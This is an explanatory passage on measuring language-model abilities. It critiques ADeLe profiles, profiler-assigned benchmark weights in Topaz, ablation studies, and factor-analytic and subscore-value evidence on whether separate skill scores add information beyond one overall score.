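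The best version reached an AUC of 75.7, with a typical gap of 10.6 percentage points, on the same items that had produced the ability scores. The random forest reached an AUC of 83.9, with a typical gap of 1.1 points, on items held back from its training. Part of the difference may come from the simple formula, which gives every curve the same steepness. Still, a developer who has only the published profile should expect less accurate predictions than those in the paper's main results.

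*ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the work, says that comparing a model's profile with a new task predicts success with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This looks like a misreading of GPT-4o's AUC of 88 on familiar tasks. That AUC came from the random forest, not the profile, and does not mean that 88% of predictions are correct. On new benchmarks, the AUC was 82.6 for GPT-4o and 71.0 for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study.

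### Scores above the top of the scale

GPT-4o could not rate any item above 5, but many models score higher than that. If a model gets 90% right at level 4 and 80% at level 5, the curve reaches 50% at 6.7. If it gets 85% at level 5 instead, the curve reaches 50% at about 8.7. The five-point difference in accuracy moves the score by two levels, and there are no questions at either score to check it. Fitting the curve to more levels would reduce this effect, but the score would still depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

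Some scales have few questions at level 5, the top level. After filtering, 1,390 questions are at level 5 for applied sciences, 13 for understanding other minds and one for verbal expression. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, which raters would apply only to the questions now at level 5.

The scales also leave out much of what people use models for today. All the questions are in text, and the models answer without tools, so a profile cannot show how well a model reads a chart or repairs a large program over several hours.

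These limits matter more for newer models. By 2026, further experiments had brought the number of profiles to 21, none of them for Anthropic's Claude models. When analysts plotted the 21 by release date, the best scores rose in a nearly straight line on almost every scale. At least one model had passed level 5 on each group of related scales. The rise is probably real, since newer models answer more of the hard questions, but the exact scores above 5 are extrapolations.

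### Anchoring the levels to people

The rubrics define the levels partly by how many people could answer, but GPT-4o assigned them without any data from human test-takers, so they may be inaccurate. The picture question is rated level 2, so by the rule of thumb only about one person in ten should be able to solve it. But it needs only a single step of proportional reasoning and offers ten options to choose from, so probably far more than a tenth of adults could solve it.

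Peter Romero and colleagues have tried to anchor the levels to the world's population, which means extrapolating from the people who took particular tests to everyone else. The analysts who plotted the 21 profiles considered this extrapolation too fragile to rely on. They used some of the same data for a more modest comparison, with 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for 13- and 14-year-olds.

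For each question, they had ADeLe ratings and the average share of students who answered correctly. They invented a student who gets a question right if at least 20% of real students do, and wrong otherwise, to represent someone at the bottom edge of the top fifth. They calculated this student's abilities for seven of ten groups of scales, much as they would for a language model. The best models overtook the student in all seven groups between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

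A real student at that rank would miss some of the easier questions and solve some of the harder ones, which would flatten the curve and could change the ability score. The comparison also covers only students in their early teens, so it can't be used to check whether a 5 corresponds to one person in 10,000. To test that, someone would have to give the hardest questions to a very large number of adults, or at least to enough specialists to estimate how rare the right answers are.

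## Do benchmarks measure the skills assigned to them?

ADeLe rates each question separately, but Topaz assigns skills to a whole benchmark in one request to its profiler. The profiler receives a short description and at most five sample items. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, so five samples leave out at least nine of them. The profiler may have learned more about a well-known benchmark in training, but an outsider cannot check what it learned.

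The instructions further restrict the answer by requiring that most skills get zero weight and that the full weight be divided among Topaz's eight, "and ONLY these". Okamoto and colleagues put no visual skill on the list, and the image-based MMMU got the same weights as the text-only MMLU-Pro. Suppose a model loses 20 points on MMMU only because it reads images badly. MMMU supplies 26.7% of the factual knowledge score, so that score falls by 0.267 × 20/87.63, or 0.061, although the model knows as much as before. That drop is larger than the published gap in factual knowledge between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which is 0.044.

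SWE-bench Verified tests code repair, yet the profiler gave logical reasoning a weight of 0.40 and code generation only 0.30. This is defensible, since a model has to find the fault before it can write the patch. A bigger problem is that the prompt doesn't define what a weight means. It tells the profiler to identify the skills most relevant to doing well on the benchmark, whereas the formula uses the weights to explain why one model scores higher than another. Every SWE-bench task requires a model to read a bug report in English, but if all the models read English equally well, reading explains none of the differences between their scores. A profiler can judge what a task requires from a few samples, but it would need the models' results to learn which skills separate them.

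### What benchmark makers say they test

A profiler that relies on a benchmark's description also depends on how clearly the benchmark's makers defined what it was meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured its target. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.524).

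In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the makers defined their target as a combination of abilities. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring these abilities separately, along with any skill that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to test. If questions about reasoning also require world knowledge, for example, evaluators should first test the models on that knowledge alone and adjust the scores.

A benchmark with a clear label can also test too narrow a range of questions. AIME, which supplies 30% of Topaz's mathematics score, comes from an exam that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that success on such problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A profiler could not tell this from a description of AIME as competition mathematics.

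### What the questions demand

ADeLe's ratings can be used to check what a benchmark measures without relying on its makers' description. Zhou and colleagues plotted how many questions in each of their 20 benchmarks fell at each level of each scale, and looked for two faults. A benchmark has poor specificity if it also requires high levels of abilities it isn't supposed to test. It has poor sensitivity if its questions cover too narrow a range of difficulty in the ability it is supposed to test.

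The Civil Service Examination, a set of questions from the benchmark AGIEval, has poor specificity. Its makers present it as a test of logical reasoning, but the questions also depend considerably on almost every other ability except spatial reasoning and verbal expression, so a model could fail them for many reasons besides poor logic. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in the reasoning section of LiveBench, which is supposed to test only logical and spatial reasoning.

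Zhou and colleagues give TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, three tests of reasoning about time, as their examples of poor sensitivity. The questions vary little in difficulty, so a model will get most of them right or most of them wrong, depending on whether it can handle that level. This finding is less direct than the one about logic, because none of ADeLe's 18 scales measures reasoning about time and they had to infer the narrow range of difficulty from other scales.

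MMLU-Pro has a better range, with questions at many levels on many scales. But its breadth is a problem for a fixed set of weights, because Topaz counts both a law question and a physics question as 40% factual knowledge, 30% logic and 30% mathematics. Zhou and colleagues argue that assigning benchmarks to a capability and averaging their accuracy mixes different abilities and levels of difficulty, and gives "highly confounded results". Topaz's formula averages accuracy in this way, although its weights at least divide each benchmark among several skills.

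### Removing an ability from a model

ADeLe shows what questions appear to demand, but a model may answer them in some other way. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to find out what models actually use by damaging one ability at a time. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and chose ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and the recall of long-term knowledge. Their procedure has four steps:

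1. **Write test questions.** OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 four-option questions for each ability. Ten postgraduates and early-career researchers, who each saw 50 of the questions, picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time.
2. **Find the important parameters.** A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. For each parameter, the researchers multiplied its value by the rate at which the model's error on the questions changes with it. The size of the result estimates how much the error would change if the parameter were zero.
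3. **Remove them.** They set the top 1.024% to zero, which produced one damaged model per ability. They changed only the MLP layers, which process each token separately, because damage to the attention layers, which connect tokens with one another, left the model producing repetitive nonsense.
4. **Measure the loss.** They ran the original and the damaged models on ten benchmarks.

The Ability Impact Score expresses the loss as a share of what the original model had achieved beyond guessing:

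AIS = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance score)

Llama 3.1 8B answers 77.1% of CommonsenseQA's questions correctly, which is 57.1 percentage points above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. An AIS of 0.064 therefore means a loss of 0.064 × 57.1, or about 3.7 percentage points. A negative AIS means the damaged model did better.

The table gives the two largest scores for each benchmark beside the score for an ability that its name or content suggests.

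| Benchmark | Content | Largest impact scores | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | Knowledge 0.091, semantic relationships 0.087 | Quantitative 0.060 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | Analogical 0.040, inductive 0.034 | Knowledge 0.008 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | Inductive 0.041, spatial 0.035 | Common sense 0.034 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions on short passages | Temporal 0.033, common sense 0.033 | Deductive 0.019 |
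| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Logic puzzles | Quantitative 0.069, deductive 0.068 | Deductive 0.068 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | Inductive 0.034, deductive 0.021 | Common sense 0.020 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday questions | Inductive 0.064, spatial 0.056 | Common sense 0.026 |
| NQ-Open | Factual questions without options | Spatial 0.094, temporal 0.094 | Knowledge 0.086 |
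| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | Semantic relationships 0.328, common sense 0.273 | None of the ten |
| MBPP | Basic Python tasks | Inductive 0.132, semantic relationships 0.122 | None of the ten |

If these numbers are right, a benchmark's label is a poor guide to the skills it measures. On GSM8K, removing quantitative reasoning did less harm than removing any of five other abilities. On CommonsenseQA, removing common sense tied for the smallest effect among the ten abilities. The effects were largest overall on the two programming tests. On one of them, MBPP, every ability had a score between 0.092 and 0.132, which fits Kim and colleagues' conclusion that coding draws on many skills at once.

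However, the published AIS values don't match the accuracies that the paper gives for two of the damaged models. Removing quantitative reasoning lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 77.3% to 74.2%, which gives an AIS of 0.040 instead of the published 0.060. Removing contextual recall lowered the NQ-Open score from 17.9% to 12.0%, which gives an AIS of 0.33, almost four times the published 0.088. The AIS values also conflict with the paper's claim that removing certain abilities raised LogiQA accuracy by one to two percentage points. The most negative AIS for LogiQA is −0.0098, and since random guessing would score 25% on average, the gain cannot have exceeded 0.0098 × 75, or 0.7 points.

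The evidence that the profiles hold for other models is also weak. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B and compared the models in pairs on a scale where 1 means identical profiles. The average was 0.64 and the lowest value 0.53, which they interpret as broad consistency. But the paper's formula would also give 0.64 to two opposite profiles, where the ten abilities have evenly spaced impact scores in one model and the same scores in reverse order in the other.

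This kind of removal, which researchers call ablation, can affect more than the ability it targets. Parameters that matter for knowledge questions may also help the model read or choose between four options, so removing them could lower GSM8K scores even if the arithmetic problems need no special knowledge. To rule this out, the researchers would have to remove the same number of parameters without targeting any ability and show that the losses followed a different pattern, but they report no such comparison. One damaged model calculated that a person who walks five minutes an hour, eight hours a day, walks 12,000 minutes in five days. The correct answer is 200. The reply was fluent, but it doesn't show whether the model had lost the ability to do arithmetic or had misread the question.

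These results also can't be used to correct Topaz's weights. None of the ten benchmarks is in Topaz, and the models have only seven or eight billion parameters. The method also needs access to a model's parameters, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give outsiders for their leading models. Finally, ablation shows what one model relies on, which may not be what makes two models differ.

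### How consistent are a profiler's labels?

Okamoto and colleagues report no second run of their profiler, no second profiler and no check by experts. The closest evidence comes from studies that label single questions, and it suggests that the prompt's wording strongly affects the labels. When Moayeri and colleagues asked GPT-4o just to list the skills a question needs, it named 6.3 on average. Their step-by-step prompt raised the average to 10.0, partly because it asked for several names per skill. A different hint in Topaz's prompt might likewise have produced a fuller table of weights.

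Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, tested repetition on a much larger scale. They asked four language models which of four skills each of 11 fraction problems required. They varied the prompt and the randomness of the output, ran every combination 100 times, and took a majority vote over the runs. When the models filled in the whole table of problems and skills directly, 87.7% of the 44 entries matched an expert table. When the models instead solved each problem and labelled the steps, only 80.9% matched, and the answers varied more from run to run. The first method matched the expert table on all four skills for about six of the 11 problems, and the second for about four.

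Some of these disagreements are not mistakes. A related test included the problem 4 4/12 − 2. Under the experts' convention, this problem requires basic fraction subtraction, but DeepSeek V4 Flash left that skill out in eight of ten runs, which is reasonable because the number being subtracted is whole. Expert tables also contain judgement calls, so matching them doesn't guarantee that a model's answer is right.

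Small differences in labels can still change people's results. Zhang, Jin and Xue cite a 2026 study in which rerunning a language model with the same settings produced a new Q-matrix that changed many test-takers' skill profiles. Majority voting did not remove the problem. They also cite a study of a reading test in which newer versions of the models agreed less with the experts than older ones, so better models may not solve it either.

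Labels that differ from the experts' can even work better. In *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a physics test whose designers had linked its 26 questions to common misconceptions about heat. GPT-5's labels agreed poorly with the designers'. Its high-confidence labels included 41 of the designers' 76 links and added 52 others. With its less certain labels included, it found 61 of the 76 but added 188 others.

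The researchers then used each table, with the neural diagnosis model that SkillEval later adapted, to predict the answers of about 614 students. The best GPT-5 table reached an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.717 for the designers' own table. GPT-5 needed worked examples from five physics education researchers to reach that score; with an earlier prompt, it had reached only 0.715. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues caution that a better fit does not prove that the labels describe how students think. Still, their result shows why the tables should not be tested only by comparing them with experts' labels.

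All three studies concern single questions, and the last two concern tests for students. It is harder to decide that a benchmark is 45% logic and 35% knowledge than to decide whether a question needs logic at all. In SkillEval's human check, people accepted 83.6% of the skills assigned to questions, but this is only weak evidence that percentages of this kind are accurate.

### A fair test of the weights

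Repetition would be the easiest part of a fair test. Several profilers from different companies could each weight Topaz's ten benchmarks 20 times, with different sample items and reworded prompts. The builder would then recompute the profiles with each set of weights and publish the range of each skill score beside its average.

The range would be narrow for some models. Gemini 3 Pro is at or near the top on almost every benchmark, so no set of weights could lower its scores much. The range would be wider for models with uneven results. For example, the published profile implies that Llama 4 Maverick reached 55% of the top score on LiveCodeBench but only 24% on SWE-bench Verified. If a second profiler assigned 0.70 of SWE-bench Verified to code generation instead of 0.30, Llama's code score would fall from 0.433 to 0.37.

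Repeating the profiling cannot reveal an error that all the profilers share, such as the missing visual skill. To find such errors, the builder needs several subject experts to weight the benchmarks independently, from a large random sample of items, before they see the profilers' answers. The experts should also be able to add an important skill that is not on the list.

The last step is to compare the weights with models' results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard requirements from the social sciences. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If the weights are right, models that do well on MATH-500 should also do well on AIME, and MATH-500 scores should correlate more strongly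 with AIME scores than with scores on a writing test.

A builder could also fit the weights to data, using separate tests of knowledge, logic and the other skills, taken by many models. The builder would work out which of these test results best predict success on each question in GPQA Diamond, then average over the questions. Topaz's data would not be enough, because its table has 31 weights above zero and the study covers only five models. The fitted weights should also be tested on questions not used in the fitting, and compared with equal weights and with the profiler's weights shuffled among the skills. If the shuffled weights predicted new results just as well, the profiler's choices would have added nothing.

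Moayeri and colleagues ran a similar test, sending each question to whichever of three models had the best record on the skills GPT-4o had listed for it, with that question left out of the record. On MMLU-Pro, this raised accuracy to 62.9%, compared with 59.5% for the best single model, so the labels carried useful information. On MMMU, it reached 58.9%, below GPT-4o's 60.4% alone. The labels were for individual questions, which gives them an advantage over Topaz's single row of weights for each benchmark.

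### The case for profiler-made weights

Such a test would take far more time or computing than producing the weights. Topaz needs one request per benchmark to a small, fast model, so a builder can add a benchmark or a ninth skill and have new weights within minutes. An expert panel might need weeks. Kim and colleagues' procedure takes about 25 minutes per ability on eight high-end graphics processors, before running any benchmarks. It also works only on models whose parameters are available.

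Topaz also lists its weights in a table, so a critic can point to the MMMU row, propose other numbers and recalculate the profile with a spreadsheet. A developer who picks a model from a leaderboard without such weights still makes assumptions about what the benchmarks test, but doesn't record them.

Okamoto and colleagues publish the weights without the profiler's one-sentence reasons, which makes the weights harder to dispute because readers cannot see why the profiler weighted SWE-bench Verified more toward logic than code. Published reasons would still need checking, since a language model's explanation may not reflect what led to its answer. Zhang, Jin and Xue treat such explanations as claims to test against outside evidence. Someone building a profile could do the same by asking an expert to judge each reason against a sample of the benchmark's questions.

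## Do separate skill scores say more than one overall score?

If models that are good at one skill were always good at the others, a developer could rank them by one overall score and lose nothing, however well the skill weights were chosen. Topaz's scores for mathematics and logical reasoning have a correlation of 0.99 across the five models, but this doesn't show that one score is enough. Three strong models and two weak ones would produce a high correlation for almost any pair of skills, and all six benchmarks behind the mathematics score also count towards logic. Finding out whether separate scores add information takes many more models, and the usual method is factor analysis.

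### How factor analysis works

A latent factor is an unobserved variable that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Suppose a large group of models takes four tests, and the scores have these correlations:

| | Algebra | Geometry | History | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Geometry | 0.81 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| History | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.64 |
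| Law | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 1 |

A single factor can explain all the correlations in the table. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. With one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for algebra and geometry and 0.8 for history and law give products of 0.81, 0.72 and 0.64, which match the table. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance, or spread of scores, that the factor explains. Averaged over the four tests, this share is (0.81 + 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.64) / 4, or 72.5%.

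Suppose instead that the four correlations between a mathematics test and a humanities test were 0.20. A single factor could no longer explain the table. If it could, the algebra–geometry correlation times the history–law correlation would equal the algebra–history correlation times the geometry–law correlation, because both products contain the same four loadings. But the first product is 0.81 × 0.64, or about 0.52, and the second is 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.04. Explaining the table would take two factors, so separate scores for mathematics and the humanities would be worth having.

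Real correlations never fit a small set of factors exactly, so researchers need a rule for how many to keep. A common rule is parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the matching factor in random data of the same size.

### The evidence for one dominant factor

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The lowest loading on this factor was 0.768, for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. MMLU-Pro loaded at 0.825, LiveCodeBench at 0.926 and GPQA Diamond, the highest, at 0.943.

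These loadings fit badly with how Topaz divides benchmarks among skills. Topaz gives GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro the same three skills and assigns half of LiveCodeBench to code. But the one-factor model implies a correlation of 0.943 × 0.926, or 0.87, between GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, and only 0.78 between GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. A model's score on GPQA Diamond's science questions would therefore predict its programming score better than it would predict its score on MMLU-Pro, the other knowledge exam.

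Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, describes two of these studies. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. They had fewer models than tasks, and their solution fell well short of the usual standards of fit. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used 591 models and tried to sort the tests into skills from a theory of human intelligence. That arrangement did not fit the data, but two factors did: a general factor, which explained 66% of the variance, and a smaller one that mixed reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

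The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changes in the models that researchers test and to collections of benchmarks that are too narrow. Narrow collections matter because a factor can only reflect the tests that went into it. The blog also mentions an analysis by Epoch AI that found two components. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models visual puzzles in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7, so this is only a hint of a separate skill.

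### An index with a single ability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has one factor by design. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a form of item response theory that treats each benchmark as if it were one item. The expected score follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as in ADeLe:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

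C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. If a is 0.1 and two models have capabilities of 150 and 145, the formula predicts scores of 73% and 62% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140, and 38% and 27% on one with a difficulty of 155.

The index's advantage is that it can compare models that took different tests. If one model took benchmarks A and B and another took B and C, the two can be compared through their results on B. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes the method as the simplest statistical framework that could do this.

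Because the formula gives each model a single capability number, the model with the higher number has the higher expected score on every benchmark. The formula cannot represent one model being better at coding and another at law. When Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tie on an overall index but differ by seven points on long documents, this kind of formula treats the difference as noise. The index is therefore not evidence that models have only one ability, though it would predict scores badly if their abilities had little in common.

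### Is the dominant factor just model size?

If someone gave reading and running tests to children aged 6 to 16, the scores would correlate strongly, because older children read better and run faster. A factor analysis would produce one "general ability" factor that was mostly age. Kearns suspected that something similar happens with language models, whose number of parameters varies far more than any comparable trait in adults.

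One study used the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BBH. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Model size explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two layers:

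score on task i = Σ_k L(i,k) × capability(k) + error(i)

capability(k) = w(k) × ln(n) + remainder(k)

The first line is ordinary factor analysis, where L(i,k) is the loading of task i on capability k. The second line adds model size, where n is the number of parameters, w(k) is how strongly capability k grows with size, and the remainder is whatever a model has beyond what its size predicts, for instance because of better training data. If w is 0.5, a model with 70 billion parameters should be 0.5 × ln(10), or 1.15, ahead of one with 7 billion. A model with a remainder of 1.15 would then match an average model ten times its size.

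Kearns also transformed the scores, because accuracy cannot rise in a straight line for ever. If c is the score expected from guessing and s is the actual score, the transformed score depends on

ln((s − c) / (1 − s))

On a task with two options, c is 0.5. Raising accuracy from 75% to 80% increases the value from 0 to 0.41, while raising it from 90% to 95% increases the value from 1.39 to 2.20. The second five-point gain therefore counts twice as much as the first.

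With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of several steps. The third appeared mostly in the largest models.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by model size, but his own comparison suggests that it split because he transformed the scores. When he transformed them without including information about size, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Size also still explained 55% of the differences on one of the new factors, more than it had explained on the old dominant one. These percentages also depend on how the software rotates the factors, and the rotation can change without affecting the fit.

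Other results in the thesis suggest that size is only part of the explanation. After Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial, and the share of total variance explained by the strongest common dimension fell from 62% to 49%. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size explained only a quarter of the variation in the general factor. But the number of parameters is a crude measure of size, and some of what remains could reflect the amount and quality of training.

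The fit results are mixed too. Among the versions with transformed scores, adding size improved the two indices that weigh fit against complexity but slightly worsened those that measure fit alone.

In the most demanding test, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the weakest 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to the missing task, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20% on it. A model's other scores predicted the missing one much better than its size did. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a rival method that summarizes scores without allowing for errors specific to each task, and 3.56 for size alone.

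The advantage over the rival method is less certain. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but one task about the order of events accounted for about 70% of the average gain. The difference was not statistically significant in Kearns's test (p = 0.64). Comparing the errors task by task, which suits the design better, gives a p-value of about 0.18.

### A general factor with skills around it

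A middle position is that models have a general ability and some separate ones as well. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures, using individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard. They preferred a bifactor model, in which

P(right) = sigmoid(a × g + b × s − d)

where g is the model's general ability, s is an ability specific to one benchmark, d is the question's difficulty, and a and b measure how much the question depends on each ability. Compared with a structure that had only the general factor, this one raised the AUC for held-out answers from 90 to 95. The specific abilities evidently carry some information.

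A good fit doesn't establish that the separate scores measure skills, because the more flexible structures could still fit well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random. Many of the leaderboard's entries are also variants of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 people would.

Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each ability changed with model size and with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The table shows the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in size and of having a chat template, which usually indicates instruction tuning. The number in brackets is the effect's reliability, which approaches 1 when the estimate is stable.

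| Ability | Tenfold increase in size | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 (0.97) | −0.22 (0.86) |
| Specific to MMLU-Pro | 0.52 (0.57) | 0.08 (0.19) |
| Specific to MATH | 0.13 (0.18) | 0.29 (0.86) |
| Specific to GPQA | 0.07 (0.20) | −0.66 (0.44) |
| Specific to MuSR | 0.04 (0.07) | −1.03 (0.47) |
| Specific to BBH | −0.05 (0.05) | −0.03 (0.05) |
| Specific to IFEval | −0.08 (0.39) | 1.82 (0.99) |

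Model size correlates mainly with general ability and, to a lesser extent, with the kind of knowledge MMLU-Pro tests. Instruction following hardly changes with size but is much higher in models with a chat template, whose general ability is slightly lower. An overall score would mix the effects of size and chat template and hide both.

Arda and colleagues found a similar pattern with SkillEval when they compared 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Of the 100 skills, 14 differed by more than chance would explain, and 11 of those, mostly in instruction following, were higher after tuning. This is probably the best evidence that language models have at least one skill worth scoring separately, because a known difference in training changes it separately from the rest.

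BBH is at the other extreme, since neither model size nor chat templates had much effect on the ability specific to it. A separate "BBH score" would add little to a good overall score.

A good overall score can be something other than the leaderboard's average. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by general ability alone, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. For a developer choosing among the leaders, how the overall score is calculated may matter more than the separate skill scores.

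### A test from school exams

Testing companies have long faced the same question. Schools and candidates want a score for each part of an exam, but the parts are short and their scores tend to correlate. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2005), the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a way to decide whether subscores are worth reporting.

A person's true subscore is the average they would get on one part of the exam over many equivalent versions. Under this method, a subscore has added value only if the observed subscore predicts the true subscore better than the total score does. On a scale from 0 to 1, the observed subscore's accuracy as a predictor equals its reliability. The total score's accuracy equals its own reliability times the square of the correlation between the true total and the true subscore.

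Suppose the mathematics part of an exam has a reliability of 0.80, the whole exam has a reliability of 0.95, and the true mathematics score and true total score have a correlation of 0.95. The total's accuracy in predicting the true mathematics score is the squared correlation times the total's reliability, or 0.95² × 0.95 = 0.86. This is higher than the mathematics subscore's 0.80, so the total predicts a candidate's true mathematics score better than the subscore does. *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025) expresses the comparison as a ratio, here 0.80/0.86, or 0.93. The subscore is justified only if this ratio is above 1.

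If the true correlation were 0.90, the total's accuracy would be 0.77, and the subscore would be more accurate. The subscore would also be more accurate if the mathematics part were long enough. About 50% more questions would raise that part's reliability to 0.86, but the subscore would need slightly more than that to overtake the total, because the added questions would make the total more reliable too.

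Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, applied the test to an exam for primary school teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects:

| Subject | Accuracy of the subscore | Accuracy of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only the mathematics subscore had added value, meaning that it predicted the true score better than the total did. The choice of predictor can make a big difference to one person. An imaginary candidate gets 12 of the 30 mathematics questions right, against an average of 19.4, but has a nearly average total. Her estimated true mathematics score is 13.1 based on the subscore and 18.3 based on the total. The subscore gives the better estimate here, but if her low score had been in science, the total would have been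 the better predictor. In a survey of 25 exams in use, 16 had no subscore with added value.

### Would a model's skill scores pass?

Language models can take much longer tests than people can, and they often differ more in ability, so their subscores can be more reliable. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the standard error near a score of 65% is 3.4 percentage points. If the standard deviation of the models' scores were 20 points, the reliability would be about 1 − 3.4²/20², or 0.97. The squared loading of 0.943 implies that even a perfect measure of the general factor would have an accuracy of only about 0.92, which is lower than 0.97, so GPQA Diamond would pass.

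The result could be different among the leading models. If they averaged 93% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the error would be 1.8 points and the reliability only 0.63. These estimates slightly understate the reliability because all the models answer the same questions. A skill score can therefore be worth reporting for a mixed group of models but nearly useless for choosing between the best three. A builder would have to repeat the test for the group that a developer is comparing.

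Even if a subscore has added value, it may not measure the skill it is named for, because a consistent formatting fault like Yi-34B-Chat's could also give it added value.

SkillEval offers the closest comparison on real language models. Arda and colleagues tested whether a model's estimated mastery of a skill helped predict its accuracy on held-out questions for that skill, after accounting for scores already available. They used the 41 skills with at least ten such questions.

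| Already allowed for | Remaining correlation | With shuffled skill labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not reported |

The first row shows that the profile contains more than overall strength. But shuffling the labels of the held-out questions within each benchmark still left a correlation of 0.22, so much of the gain came from knowing which benchmark a question belonged to. The second row is better evidence for the skills, since the shuffled labels had no predictive value there. The last row shows that the 100 skill scores added almost nothing to plain percentage scores on the benchmarks' existing subtasks, such as geometry or web-of-lies puzzles.

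If the percentages for existing subtasks do as well as the skills, a builder can skip the profiler, the clustering and the neural network. The skills could still be useful for a benchmark that has no subtasks, or as a shorter list that people find easier to read.

### Choosing a model for each question

Choosing a model for each question is a more practical test, because an overall score always leads to the same choice. ADeLe's ratings predicted answers better than a single difficulty rating did, which suggests that choosing this way could help. Arda and colleagues used SkillEval to pick one of 3,811 models for each of 1,905 new questions. The models it picked were right 65.7% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those picked by IRTNet, the method with unnamed abilities, and 61.6% for the best single model, calme-3.2-instruct-78b.

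The gain of 4.1 percentage points amounts to about 78 questions. More than half of them come from MATH, as the results by benchmark show:

| Benchmark | Questions | Best single model | Model with the highest IRT ability | SkillEval's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 1,159 | 71.6% | 69.0% | 73.5% |
| MATH | 264 | 37.5% | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| GPQA | 246 | 37.0% | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| MuSR | 136 | 52.9% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
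| IFEval | 100 | 81.0% | 68.0% | 82.0% |

The fourth column comes from a simple item response model that gives each language model one ability score, so it too shows the result of using a single language model for every question. That language model is much better at mathematics than calme. A developer who used it for MATH and GPQA, and calme for everything else, would answer about 64.1% of the questions correctly. This rule was chosen with the results already known, but it achieves over 60% of SkillEval's gain using only two language models and no information about a question's skills beyond the name of its benchmark.

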